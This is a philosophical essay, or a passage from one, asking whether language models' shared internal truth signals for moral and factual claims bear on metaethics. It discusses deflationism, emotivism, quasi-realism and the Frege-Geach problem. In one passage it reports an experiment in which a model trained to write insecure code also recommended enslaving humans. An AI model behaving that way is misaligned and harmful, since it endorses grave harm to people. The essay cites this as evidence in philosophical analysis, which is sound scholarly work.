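# What shared representations of moral and factual claims in language models show about metaethics: minimal truth, quasi-realism and the tests that remain

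## State the inference that is being judged

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of moral judgment. Metaethicists ask what state of mind people are in when they judge that stealing is wrong, whether such a judgment can be true or false, and whether the world contains moral facts for it to describe. Whether stealing is in fact wrong is a question for normative ethics. Until recently, researchers could study only human moral judgments. Large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots) now produce moral judgments on request, and researchers can measure what happens inside a model as it does so. Some studies suggest that models handle moral and factual claims partly through the same internal signals.

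Someone with a finding of that kind in hand may feel drawn to a large conclusion:

1. A language model represents "stealing is wrong" in the same way as it represents "Paris is in France".
2. The model holds "Paris is in France" as a belief.
3. So the model holds "stealing is wrong" as a belief.
4. So moral judgments are beliefs.
5. So there are moral facts.

The inference's starting point, that language models represent moral and factual claims in the same way, has real support but is overstated. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built sets of true and false statements of five kinds, one of them ethical. A simple classifier trained on any one kind distinguished true from false statements well in the other four, but the researchers also found signals specific to each kind.

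The remaining steps of the inference rely on more assumptions. To say that a model *believes* that Paris is in France is an interpretation. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that even much more capable systems need not have beliefs, emotions or desires in the human sense, so neither of the main theories of moral judgment fits them without revision. Inferring shared belief from shared signals also requires the unstated premise that if a model processes two claims alike, it must hold them in the same kind of state. Finally, a conclusion about moral judgments in general includes those of people, but all the measurements are of machines.

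Nobody seems to have defended the whole chain in print, so it is best treated as an argument form and not attributed to anyone. Looser versions do circulate, such as the blogger apxhard's *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, which argues from the success of next-word prediction to the reality of value. Part of the case rests on an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also recommended enslaving humans. According to apxhard, this spread from one domain to another makes sense if value is a single real thing, but it makes equal sense if people's talk about different kinds of bad conduct is connected and the model has learned the connections.

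davidad, who directs a research programme on AI safety at the British agency ARIA, makes a more closely related argument. In *Dialogue*, davidad and Alfour argue over whether recent models have found a "natural abstraction" of good, roughly a concept that independent minds would discover and broadly agree on. davidad says these models' behaviour is "vastly more likely" if superhuman ability across the board brings superhuman morality with it than if strategic ability can exist without moral ability. Alfour replies that models give contradictory moral answers that depend heavily on the prompt. In a second conversation, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Vals and davidad discuss davidad's further claim that ethics has a structure independent of any mind, towards which reflection converges. davidad bases that claim on a theory of how minds across a multiverse would coordinate,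 not on anything models do. Models matter more to davidad's belief in a natural abstraction of good, which davidad held long before language models existed, later doubted, and became more confident in again by talking to them. Neither davidad nor apxhard argues from measurements of a model's internals or from the claim that moral judgments are beliefs.

### The positions in dispute

Cognitivists hold that moral judgments are beliefs. Moral judgments therefore represent things as being some way, and can be true or false in the same sense as the belief that Paris is in France. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments are fundamentally practical states such as approval, disapproval or plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* separates the claim that moral sentences have no substantial truth conditions from the claim that the states of mind they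 express are not beliefs. Noncognitivists typically accept both claims, though most now accept them only in a weakened form.

Philosophers often distinguish practical states from beliefs by their direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit desires and similar states. When the gauge reads empty, a driver who believes that the tank is full drops the belief, but one who wants it to be full keeps the desire and looks for a petrol station. Noncognitivists classify the judgment that stealing is wrong as a desire-like state.

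The early noncognitivists had different reasons for this. A. J. Ayer, whose version is called emotivism, rejected moral properties that observation could never verify. He compared "lying is wrong" to "Lying!!", where the exclamation marks show a special sort of disapproval. C. L. Stevenson started from ordinary moral talk and its close tie to motivation. Both distinguished expressing an attitude from reporting one. Someone who boos a speaker expresses disapproval, and the boo is neither true nor false, whereas someone who says "I disapprove of that speaker" makes a statement about herself that could be a lie.

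Expressivists, in the sense used here, add a positive account of meaning to the noncognitivist's account of mind. They hold that a moral sentence means what it does because of the practical state it expresses. *Expressivism* (van Roojen, 2015) describes most contemporary expressivists as quasi-realists, who start from practical attitudes and try to justify everyday talk of moral truth, belief and fact on that basis.

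Cognitivists disagree among themselves about whether moral beliefs are true, and noncognitivists about what to do with the word "true":

| Position | What it is to judge that stealing is wrong | Are any moral claims true? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | To have a belief about a moral fact | Yes, many of them, in a robust sense |
| Subjectivism | To have a belief about what some person or group approves of | Yes, whenever the approval is as described |
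| Error theory | To have a belief that presupposes moral facts | No, because there are no such facts |
| Early emotivism | To have a feeling of disapproval | No, and none is false either |
| Quasi-realism | To have a practical attitude, such as disapproval or a plan | Yes, in the everyday sense of "true", with no robust property behind the word |

### Why moral belief does not bring moral facts with it

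The step from "moral judgments are beliefs" to "there are moral facts" fails whatever the measurements show. Realists and error theorists agree that moral judgments are beliefs, but disagree about whether anything in the world makes those beliefs true. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, thought that ordinary moral talk presupposes objective moral properties and that none exist. In Lu's summary of the case, such properties would be unlike anything in our best scientific picture of the world, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. Mackie could accept the first four steps of the inference without giving up any of this. Similarly, people who feared witches sincerely held beliefs about them, and reasoned from and acted on those beliefs, even though witches did not exist.

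Subjectivists reject the same step for a different reason. They hold that moral beliefs are often true, but only because somebody approves or disapproves of something. If facts about approval and disapproval count as moral facts, they are still psychological facts, which is much less than most people who draw the inference hope to establish.

A model that separates true moral claims from false ones is picking up some difference between them, as a realist might point out, but it need not be a difference in moral truth. Ying and colleagues treat statements of behaviour "generally recognized as ethical", such as telling a jury the correct information, as ethical truths. An error theorist can accept that people generally recognise some behaviour as ethical, that they write accordingly, and that a model trained on their writing learns the pattern. The classifiers in the same study also transferred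 to fictional truths, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, and nobody takes that as evidence that Mordor exists.

The objection has a subtler version. Some realists, such as Richard Boyd and David Brink, take moral facts to be natural facts, and a realist of this kind may well think that these facts have helped to shape human opinion. If so, human writing would have been different without them, and so would the models. But the difference would be in *which* moral claims people accept. If the shared signal bears on anything, it bears on the separate question of whether people accept those claims as beliefs. An argument for moral facts from the content of moral opinion needs different evidence, such as evidence that opinion converges and that moral facts explain the convergence better than shared needs and shared history do.

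This leaves the shorter inference, which concludes only that moral judgments are beliefs. That conclusion would still be a considerable result, because noncognitivists have denied it for most of a century.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes the next word from them. Each list has 8,192 entries in the main model that Ying and colleagues studied, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that "Paris is in France" and other true factual sentences land near the point (2, 1), and that "Paris is in Spain" and other false ones land near (−2, 1). The arrow from the false group to the true group, (4, 0), is a *direction*, a line through the space of activations along which some property varies, here whether the sentence is true. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read such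 a property off the activations. Here it only has to check whether the first number is above zero. Suppose the model then processes moral sentences that were not used to train the probe. If "stealing is wrong" lands at (1.5, −1) and "stealing is kind" at (−1.5, −1), the probe sorts them correctly, and researchers say that it *transfers*. The second number still distinguishes moral sentences from factual ones, so two kinds of claim can share a direction without having identical representations. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations in order to change the output. Adding (4, 0) to the activations for "Paris is in Spain" moves them from (−2, 1) to (2, 1). If the model then labels the sentence true, the direction plays some part in producing the answer. Successful probing alone would not show this, because a probe may pick up a pattern that the model never uses.

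Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did all of this with factual sentences. One of their probes is the direction from the average activation for false sentences to the average for true ones, as in the toy case. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("eighty-one is larger than fifty-four") were more than 92% accurate on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. In their strongest steering result, they subtracted a truth direction from the activations for true sentences. This moved the model from answering "true" with an average probability of 77% to answering "false" with an average probability of 92%.

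They also cautioned about the word "truth". All of their sentences were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments cannot distinguish true statements from widely believed ones. The difference matters far more for moral claims than for the location of Paris, because a realist and an error theorist can agree on what people widely believe about right and wrong while disagreeing about whether any of those beliefs are true.

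### When a finding favours one theory over another

The shared representation of moral and factual claims in language models supports cognitivism only if it is more likely under cognitivism than under rival theories. The inference being judged leaves out this comparison. It moves from the fact that cognitivists would expect a shared representation, and that the models show one, to the conclusion that cognitivism gains support. Suppose the police find a man's fingerprints on a kitchen door. If he lives in the house, the prints are not evidence that he is the burglar, because they would be expected there even if he were innocent. His prints on a neighbour's safe would be evidence, because an innocent man would be unlikely to leave them there.

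The *likelihood ratio* puts this into a formula. For a finding and two rival theories A and B, it is

P(finding given A) / P(finding given B)

where P(finding given A) is the probability that one should have assigned to the finding, before looking, on the supposition that A is true. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 leaves the balance between them where it was. If cognitivists should have expected the overlap with a probability of 0.9 and noncognitivists with a probability of 0.3, the ratio is 3 and the finding tells in favour of cognitivism. If both should have expected it with a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 1, however carefully the experimenters worked. To get new odds on the two theories one multiplies the old odds by the ratio. A finding favours one theory over another only through this number. That a theory fits the finding well, or that its defenders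 are pleased to see it, counts for nothing until someone has asked how well the rival fits.

For realism against error theory, the ratio on the overlap is close to 1, for the reasons already given. For cognitivism against noncognitivism, it depends on the version of noncognitivism. Ayer denied that moral sentences are true or false at all, so a signal common to "stealing is wrong" and "Paris is in France" might seem surprising on his view. A quasi-realist accepts that people call moral claims true, assert them, reason from them and say that they believe them. If minimalists are right that there is no more to truth than the equivalence between "it is true that stealing is wrong" and "stealing is wrong", the quasi-realist can also call moral claims true exactly as everyone else does. Language models learn from the writing of people who talk this way, so the shared signal is less surprising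 on the quasi-realist's view.

The wording of the finding also matters. A loose description, such as "moral and factual claims share some internal signal", is easy to reconcile with every theory. A much more specific one may be more probable under some of the rival theories than under others, for example "a probe trained on factual claims sorts moral claims almost as well as factual ones, and steering along its direction changes the model's moral answers".

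These probabilities have to be reconstructed. Ayer and Mackie wrote long before there were language models, and no theory of what moral judgments are has consequences for activations until someone adds assumptions about how a model comes to resemble the people whose writing it learned from. Any figure for what a noncognitivist should have expected is therefore open to challenge on those assumptions as much as on the theory. The question is whether noncognitivists, on the best reconstruction of their view, should have expected the overlap as much as cognitivists should.

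## Work out what a minimal theory of truth predicts

Researchers train truth probes on sentences they have labelled true or false. Whether noncognitivists should have expected such a probe to work on moral sentences depends partly on what people are doing when they call something true. Many philosophers have tried to say what the nature of truth is, proposing, for instance, that a true claim corresponds to the facts or belongs to a coherent set of beliefs. If truth has such a nature, one can ask whether moral claims can be true in that sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, deflationists hold that these proposals all wrongly assume that truth has a nature to discover.

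### What the word "true" is for

Frank Ramsey argued in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore, that there is "no separate problem of truth but merely a linguistic muddle". Someone who says it is true that Caesar was murdered is just saying that Caesar was murdered. The extra words may add emphasis or show where the statement belongs in an argument, without adding to what is being claimed.

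Ramsey saw that this treatment does not work for some sentences. If I say "he is always right", I mean that whatever he asserts is true, and I cannot just delete "true" because I have not named a particular assertion. Ramsey's paraphrase was "for all *p*, if he asserts *p*, then *p*". This sounds unfinished only because we expect a verb at the end and forget that *p* already contains one. The phrase "he asserts *p*" is still hard to analyse. Ramsey concluded that the real problem concerns judgment and assertion, and that whoever solves it has also solved the problem of truth. If so, we cannot work out what state of mind a moral judgment is by studying the word "true".

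W. V. Quine thought we need the word "true" for cases where we can't repeat the sentences we want to endorse. Calling a sentence true cancels its quotation marks, so saying that the sentence "snow is white" is true amounts to saying that snow is white, and we could simply say that instead. But suppose a witness talks for an hour, and a juror who trusts her completely misses parts of it. He wants to accept that if she said the shop shut at six, then it did; that if she said it was wrong to charge the old man twice, then it was; and so on for anything she might have said. He can't go through this endless list of conditionals one by one, but he can accept them all by accepting that everything she said is true. When he later finds out that she said the shop shut at six, he can conclude that it did.

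The most developed theory of this kind is the minimalism of Horwich (1998), in *Truth*. It consists of the instances of a single schema, the equivalence schema:

The proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*.

A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what people believe, doubt or assert. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. Horwich's opening examples of the schema include the proposition that lying is bad, which is true if and only if lying is bad. Understanding the word "true" means being inclined to accept instances of the schema, and Horwich thinks this inclination explains everything else we do with the word.

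Horwich rejects Ramsey's view that "true" is redundant. From "Oscar's claim is true" and "Oscar's claim is that snow is white", we infer that snow is white. To make sense of that inference, we have to treat "true" as a predicate that applies to Oscar's claim, as "brilliant" might. Horwich therefore grants that truth is a property, but denies that it has an underlying nature of the kind that physicists can describe for magnetism and biologists for diabetes.

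A minimalist would say that there is nothing all truths have in common, so a "truth direction" can't represent such a thing. It could still represent something that goes along with calling a sentence true, such as the model's own acceptance of the sentence or the fact that most people accept it.

O'Leary-Hawthorne and Oppy distinguish six main varieties of minimalism in *Minimalism And Truth*. The discussion below relies only on the equivalence between a claim and the statement that the claim is true, which Ramsey, Quine and Horwich all accept in some form.

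### Ayer's two chapters

Ayer also accepted a minimal theory of truth, which is awkward for an emotivist. He argued in one chapter of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that "is true" is logically superfluous. Someone who says that the proposition "Queen Anne is dead" is true is only saying that Queen Anne is dead, and "true" and "false" simply mark assertion and denial. In the next chapter he argued that "stealing money is wrong" expresses nothing that can be true or false.

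Suppose one person says "stealing is wrong" and another replies "that's true". If "true" only marks an assertion, the second speaker has done no more than the first. Ayer's account of the word therefore doesn't explain why the first remark would be acceptable and the reply a mistake.

Ayer avoided this result by denying that moral sentences express propositions. He held that a proposition is either true by virtue of meaning alone or testable by some possible observation, and that "stealing is wrong" is neither. It does not mean that people disapprove of stealing, since one can say without contradiction that something people approve of is wrong. Nor does it attribute to stealing a moral quality beyond the reach of observation, since Ayer had ruled out such qualities. So the equivalence does not apply to it, just as it does not apply to a cry of pain.

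This is consistent, but it depends entirely on the verification test. Ayer defined a proposition as a class of sentences that have the same significance for everyone who understands them. "Stealing is wrong" and its translations seem to form such a class, unless we already assume that only testable sentences have the relevant kind of significance. Few philosophers now accept the verification test. Without it, or another test to replace it, Ayer's own view of truth allows moral sentences to be true or false.

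Ayer thought that "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" states exactly what "you stole that money" states, with a tone of horror added. Sentences that mix moral and factual content in this way can therefore be true or false. If a probe correctly sorted them into true and false, that would be consistent with his view, because the probe might be responding only to the theft. Only purely moral sentences, such as "stealing is wrong", test his view.

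Ayer could also have explained why people say "that's true" about moral claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an expressivist account of truth claims on which "*p* is true" expresses agreement with *p*. Ayer could have said that people use the words loosely to agree with each other's feelings as well as their statements, while insisting that only statements are strictly true. He did not say this, but it would have required little change to his view. An emotivist who does say it has nearly as much reason as a quasi-realist to expect a common signal of agreement. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence against early emotivism than it looks.

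### From the schema to a shared signal

To assent to a claim, in the sense used here, is to accept it, whatever it is about. The route from the equivalence schema to a shared signal of assent has four steps:

1. Anyone who has mastered the word "true" and accepts *p* is committed to accepting that *p* is true, and the other way round.
2. This holds whatever *p* is about.
3. So, to decide whether to call a claim true, a competent speaker has to know only whether she accepts it. She does not have to check its subject matter.
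4. So a system with one internal signal of assent can use it to apply "true" on every topic. It does not need another signal for morals.

The first two steps come from Horwich. The other two are a reconstruction, since Horwich was writing about what speakers are inclined to accept and had no reason to discuss internal signals.

The second step needs defending because the schema has exceptions. Applying it to the sentence "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction. Horwich excludes such instances, but only as many as he must to avoid paradox, so moral claims as a class stay in.

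Horwich discusses a more relevant worry, raised by Mark Richard. Some people affirm that killing is wrong but regard the claim as "non-factual", and so as neither true nor false. They seem to follow a restricted schema: *if* "p" has factual content, then the proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*. Horwich allows that certain philosophers may use "true" this way, but argues that everyone also needs the unrestricted schema. The juror wants to accept everything the witness said, including what she said about overcharging the old man. If "true" applied only to factual claims, he could not do this by saying "everything she said is true".

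The two schemas predict different uses of "true". A speaker who followed the restricted schema would have to check whether a claim was factual before calling it true, and would not call moral claims true even when she accepted them. A model that readily labels "stealing is wrong" as true is not behaving like that speaker.

The juror's case also supports a slightly stronger claim than the fourth step. One false statement, whether about closing times or about right and wrong, makes "everything she said is true" false. A system that can judge mixed testimony must therefore combine its moral and factual verdicts somewhere, in a form that lets either kind change the answer. But it might combine them only at the end, when it chooses between the words "true" and "false".

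### Why the schema permits separate signals too

Minimalism is a theory of the concept of truth. It describes what someone who has the concept is inclined to accept, but it implies nothing about how a brain or a computer produces that inclination.

Suppose one system stores all its verdicts in the same place and checks there when asked whether a claim is true. A second system stores moral verdicts separately from all others, and each store has its own connection to the word "true". Both systems accept every instance of the equivalence schema, so by Horwich's standard they understand the word equally well. But a probe trained on factual claims would transfer to moral claims in the first system and might fail completely in the second. A minimalist could accept either result without revising the theory.

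Ramsey's account of belief leads to the same conclusion. Ramsey pointed out that a person can reject a claim either by feeling disbelief towards the words "*p*" or by feeling belief towards the words "not-*p*". He counted these different mental occurrences as the same attitude because they have many of their causes and effects in common. By that standard, two quite different signals in a model could both amount to assent if they arose in similar ways and had similar effects on what the model went on to assert and infer. Nor does the same signal appearing in two cases guarantee that the attitude is the same in both, since the other causes and effects may differ.

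Minimalism permits a shared signal, but it predicts one only if we add an assumption about learning. This *economy assumption* is that a system that has to learn many tasks with limited resources will tend to use one internal signal for several of them where one is enough. The assumption is empirical and could be false even if minimalism is true. The mixture of shared and specific signals that Ying and colleagues found is roughly what one would expect if models economise a good deal but not completely. But it would be circular to use that result to support the economy assumption and then credit minimalism with predicting it. The assumption needs independent support, such as evidence that models use one signal for negation whatever the topic.

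Cognitivists need the economy assumption too. Even if moral and factual judgments are all beliefs, a system might store its beliefs about ethics separately from its beliefs about geography. The assumption therefore makes a shared signal more likely on both theories, so it does little to favor either.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the economy assumption holds for a given model, and that the chance of a shared signal is 95% if it holds and 20% if it doesn't. The probability of a shared signal is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725. If cognitivists and minimalist noncognitivists both accept these figures, the likelihood ratio is 1. A cognitivist might reply that states of the same kind tend to share signals even in a system that does not economise, and raise the 20% to 40%. The probability is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785 and the ratio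 is about 1.08, which is barely any evidence for cognitivism. The more confident we are that the model economises, the closer the ratio is to 1.

The derivation also covers only the step from accepting a claim to calling it true, and leaves open how the system came to accept the claim. In their steering experiment, Marks and Tegmark intervened on how a model labels sentences true or false. Given the schema, it would be natural for moral and factual sentences to share a signal in this task. If someone repeated the experiment with moral sentences, using a direction found from factual ones, and the labels changed, that would be good evidence that the model applies the labels to both in the same way. The model might still have reached its moral verdicts through an entirely different process from its factual ones.

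### Whether truth-aptness comes cheap

A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "The shop is shut" is truth-apt, but the command "Shut the shop!" is not. The equivalence schema explains what it is to call a proposition true, but Ayer's case shows that we may still have to ask which sentences express propositions. Oppy's *Minimalism, Fiction and Ethical Truth* distinguishes local minimalists, who give minimal accounts of only some semantic expressions, from global minimalists, who give minimal accounts of them all. Much of the 1990s debate was about whether a noncognitivist could remain a local minimalist, with a minimal account of "true" and a demanding account of truth-aptness.

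Paul Boghossian's 1990 paper "The Status of Content" started this debate. The paper is about nonfactualism, the view that the sentences of some area are meaningful but have no truth conditions, because their predicates do not stand for properties. Ayer held this view about ethics. Boghossian argued that if truth is minimal, any meaningful declarative sentence has a truth condition, which the schema supplies. For example, "stealing is wrong" is true if and only if stealing is wrong. Anyone who denies that this sentence has a truth condition must have a more robust kind of truth in mind. So Ayer could not consistently be both a deflationist and an emotivist.

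Boghossian was mainly interested in nonfactualism about content, or what thoughts and sentences mean. *Eliminative Materialism* (Wright 1993) describes such a view, on which there are no real facts about content but talk of content keeps some other role. If Boghossian is right, this view is in worse trouble than Ayer's. Its defender needs robust truth to deny that statements about truth conditions are factual. But if truth is a robust property, it is hard to see how statements about the conditions under which sentences have that property could fail to be factual. Boghossian made a similar objection to deflationists who say that "true" does not stand for a property, since they seem to need a robust notion of property to say so. Horwich largely avoids this objection by agreeing that truth is a property and denying only that it has an underlying nature.

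The doctoral dissertation *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism* (1994) replies that Boghossian's more interesting objection relies on a vague, unexplained notion of factuality, which deflationists should reject. Deflationism then claims only that "true" has one important use, which is to state generalisations that we could not state without it. This reply may well rescue deflationism, but it does little for Ayer, who needs some notion of factuality to say what moral sentences lack.

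If Boghossian is right, the transfer of a truth probe to moral sentences cannot show that they are truth-apt. On a minimal theory, they are already truth-apt because they are meaningful and declarative. On a robust theory, the question is open, but the transfer bears on it only if the probe's direction tracks robust truth and not merely people's readiness to call a sentence true. To find out which it tracks, researchers would need false sentences that people readily call true. They could use common misconceptions for geography, but there is no agreed list of such sentences for ethics.

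In *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994), Jackson, Oppy and Smith offered noncognitivists a way to avoid Boghossian's conclusion. They took no side on whether truth is minimal, but argued that truth-aptness is not. Their opponents held that a sentence is truth-apt if it has declarative grammar and settled standards of correct use. Jackson, Oppy and Smith replied that a truth-apt sentence is one people can use to say what they believe, and that believing something takes more than being ready to utter a sentence. Beliefs respond to evidence, for example, and combine with desires to produce action. If moral judgments do not behave this way, moral sentences are not truth-apt, even though they have declarative grammar. A noncognitivist can therefore deny that moral sentences are truth-apt without appealing to robust truth.

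On this view, too, a shared direction would show only that a model treats moral sentences as it treats truth-apt ones when it has to label them. We would still have to ask whether the state behind the label behaves like a belief, and in particular what changes it and what it leads to.

The debate continued in *Analysis* the same year, when Michael Smith argued that expressivists should welcome minimalism about truth because it leaves open whether moral sentences express beliefs. John Divers and Alexander Miller replied that they should not. They argued that if truth-aptness is also minimal, moral sentences are truth-apt because of their grammar and the standards for using them. Anyone who sincerely asserts a truth-apt sentence expresses a belief, so sincere moral assertions express beliefs. Smith (1994) answered in *Minimalism, Truth-Aptitude, and Belief* that grammar and standards of use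 are not enough to make a sentence truth-apt, because one must first show that the states it expresses are beliefs.

If Divers and Miller are right, ordinary grammar and usage are enough to establish that people have moral beliefs. A shared direction in a model would confirm at most that the model has learned that grammar and usage. If Smith is right, whether moral judgments are beliefs is a substantive question, and a shared direction does not settle it by itself. Smith's sense of "belief" seems better suited to the dispute with noncognitivists, who accept that people assert moral sentences sincerely but deny that the state behind the assertion works like a belief about where Paris is.

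Horwich, by contrast, thought noncognitivists had got into difficulty by stating their view as a denial that moral sentences are true or false, and that they should stop doing so. People do say "it's true that murder is wrong", and *Quasirealism as Semantic Dispensability* says that an expressivism with no room for such remarks "makes poor predictions" about the language we speak. Horwich suggested that emotivists should instead make a claim about meaning. Very roughly, "X is good" means what it does because a person asserts it when and only when she wants X, though it does not mean "I want X". On this view, there are still moral propositions, beliefs and truths in the everyday sense, and the usual rules of logic still apply.

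An emotivist of this sort would expect "true" to work the same way for moral and factual claims and so, given the economy assumption, would expect a single truth direction to serve for both. Speakers should still come to assent differently, by wanting something in the moral case and by weighing evidence in the factual one. A probe that measures only whether the model assents could not detect that difference.

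## Work out what quasi-realism predicts

Horwich's proposal for emotivists is to explain what "X is good" means by when people assert it, but people also use moral sentences without asserting them. Someone who says "if stealing is wrong, getting your brother to steal is wrong" need not disapprove of stealing. She may be undecided, or about to argue that neither is wrong. An expressivist who explains the meaning of "stealing is wrong" by the disapproval it expresses still has to say what those words mean in the conditional, where they don't express disapproval. Quasi-realists have offered different answers since the 1980s, and how much they should expect moral and factual judgments to have in common depends on which answer is right.

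### The Frege-Geach problem

Peter Geach raised the difficulty in the 1960s, building on Gottlob Frege's point that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. It is easiest to see in an argument:

1. Stealing is wrong.
2. If stealing is wrong, getting your brother to steal is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to steal is wrong.

The argument is valid only if "stealing is wrong" means the same in both premises. If the meaning shifted, the argument would fail in the same way as an example in Woods's *The Frege-Geach Problem* (2017): Barclays is a bank, banks are the shores of bodies of water, so Barclays is the shore of a body of water. Ayer's view that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval fits the first premise well enough. But a person can sincerely accept the conditional without disapproving of stealing, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out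 about a similar example. Ayer therefore seems forced to say that the words change their meaning and that the argument is a fallacy.

Comparing moral judgments to commands, as R. M. Hare did, does not help much. Moral sentences can go in either half of a conditional, as factual ones can, but a command cannot go in the "if" half. "If the shop is shut, come home" is good English, but "if come home, the shop is shut" is not.

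Minimalists about truth answer that the equivalence schema supplies a truth condition for "stealing is wrong", and the ordinary rules for "if" then determine when the whole conditional is true. In James Dreier's reply, which Woods adapts, people greet Bob by saying "Bob is hiyo". By the schema, "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, but we still have no idea what someone would mean by "if Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton". We can know that people use a sentence to greet someone, and that it has declarative grammar, without knowing what it contributes to a longer sentence. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, the two leading quasi-realists, both accept that they have more to explain.

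### Blackburn's two answers

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn proposed that conditionals like the one about your brother express higher-order attitudes, meaning attitudes towards other attitudes. Someone who accepts that conditional approves of letting disapproval of stealing lead to disapproval of getting your brother to steal. If she disapproves of stealing but does not mind getting her brother to do it, her attitudes clash by her own standards, and she has what Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility". Blackburn meant this clash to explain what is wrong with accepting the argument's premises and rejecting its conclusion.

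Schroeder (2011), in *Higher-Order Attitudes, Frege's Abyss, and the Truth in Propositions*, restates the proposal in terms of disapproval, because a person who approves of one combination of attitudes might also approve of the opposite combination. In this version, the conditional expresses disapproval of a state of mind, namely disapproving of stealing without disapproving of getting your brother to steal. Anyone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion is in the state she disapproves of.

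Mark van Roojen found a serious problem with this. If "wrong" expresses disapproval, the conditional expresses the same attitude as "it is wrong to disapprove of stealing without disapproving of getting your brother to steal", so the two sentences should support the same inferences, but they don't. Suppose you have promised your mother never to disapprove of stealing without also disapproving of getting your brother to steal. Disapproving of only the first might then be wrong, but that and the wrongness of stealing would not imply that getting your brother to steal is wrong.

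Schroeder's solution uses a different higher-order attitude, disagreement, which he says both "not" and "false" express. The conditional "if P, then Q" then expresses the same state as "it is false that P and not Q". Those two sentences support the same inferences, at least on the simplest logical reading of "if". Schroeder offers this as a toy theory and leaves open whether disagreement obeys all the rules that logic requires. But a shared signal is easy to derive from it, because on this account the attitude is the same whether one disagrees with someone's belief that stealing is common or with someone's disapproval of stealing. A system that worked this way and avoided duplicate signals could use one signal of dissent for every topic.

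Blackburn took another approach in "Attitudes and Contents" (1988), which models moral commitments on consistent sets of sentences. A set of sentences is consistent if they could all be true together. Roughly, a set of attitudes is consistent if everything they call for could be realised together. Logicians can test sentences for consistency by drawing a tree. "P or Q" splits into a branch with P and a branch with Q, a branch closes when it contains a contradiction, and the set is consistent if at least one branch stays open. Blackburn described a person who accepts a disjunction as tied to such a tree. As Woods explains, someone who says "lying is wrong or stealing is wrong" commits herself to disapproving of lying or of stealing, but not of either in particular. If she then decides that lying is fine, she has to disapprove of stealing or give up one of those two views.

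The conditional about your brother also gives a tree with two branches. On the first you tolerate stealing, and on the second you disapprove of getting your brother to steal. Disapproving of stealing closes the first branch, so only the second remains. The method also works for sentences that mix moral and factual claims. If a person accepts "stealing is wrong or the shop is insured", one branch has disapproval of stealing and the other has the belief that the shop is insured. If she learns that the shop has no insurance, she has to disapprove of stealing.

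Woods thinks that this avoids van Roojen's objection, because a commitment is not a further piece of disapproval. Schroeder thinks that the objection returns as soon as we introduce a predicate that expresses being tied to a tree. A concession Blackburn made in the same paper matters more than this dispute for interpreting results from models. He allowed that "not" might work somewhat differently in moral and factual sentences, as long as there is "sufficient similarity of logical role" for people to find ordinary logic irresistible in both. A quasi-realist of Blackburn's kind should therefore expect people to follow the same patterns of inference about morals and facts, but can easily accept that two different mechanisms produce them.

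### Wrong whatever we think

People also say things like "stealing would be wrong even if we all approved of it". Blackburn reads this as another moral commitment, although it sounds like a claim that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes, which no expressivist could accept. On his reading, the speaker imagines a society that approves of stealing and, keeping her own standards, disapproves of what its members do. She objects to the harm done to the victims, which the thieves' approval does not reduce. The claim that stealing is wrong *only because* we disapprove of it is also a moral claim on this reading, and a bad one, since it would excuse theft if we came to approve of it.

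Critics reply that the sentence has a second meaning, which concerns the nature of wrongness rather than what to condemn. On that meaning, they argue, expressivists have to admit that wrongness depends on us. Blackburn denies that the sentence has this second meaning. Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, argues that philosophers have used "quasi-realism" for two different views. Köhler calls one conciliatory expressivism and counts it as a position in metaethics. The other, quasi-realism proper, is a first-order view, which means it belongs to ethics itself.

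This dispute makes little difference to what we should expect of a language model. Blackburn's account implies that ordinary speakers will say stealing would be wrong whatever anyone thought, much as they say Paris would be in France whatever anyone thought. If a model trained on their writing treats the two claims alike in this respect, that is not evidence against quasi-realism.

### Gibbard's pairs of worlds and norms

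Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) has the most systematic treatment of complex moral sentences. It starts from a standard way of representing a factual claim, as the set of possible worlds (ways the world might be) in which the claim is true. Someone who believes the claim rules out all the other worlds. Gibbard pairs worlds with complete sets of norms, each of which classes every kind of action as required, permitted or forbidden. A moral or factual judgment rules out some of these pairs, and the remaining pairs represent its content.

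A simple example has two worlds and two norms. Ann lied in world w1 but not in world w2. Norm n1 forbids lying, and norm n2 permits it.

| | n1: lying forbidden | n2: lying permitted |
|---|---|---|
| w1: Ann lied | (w1, n1) | (w1, n2) |
| w2: Ann did not lie | (w2, n1) | (w2, n2) |

"Ann lied" keeps the top row, {(w1, n1), (w1, n2)}, and "lying is wrong" keeps the left-hand column, {(w1, n1), (w2, n1)}. Someone who accepts both is left with the only pair in both sets, (w1, n1). If lying is the only thing Ann might have done wrong, "Ann did wrong" also keeps only that pair. The argument from "Ann lied" and "lying is wrong" to "Ann did wrong" is valid because every pair that fits both premises also fits the conclusion.

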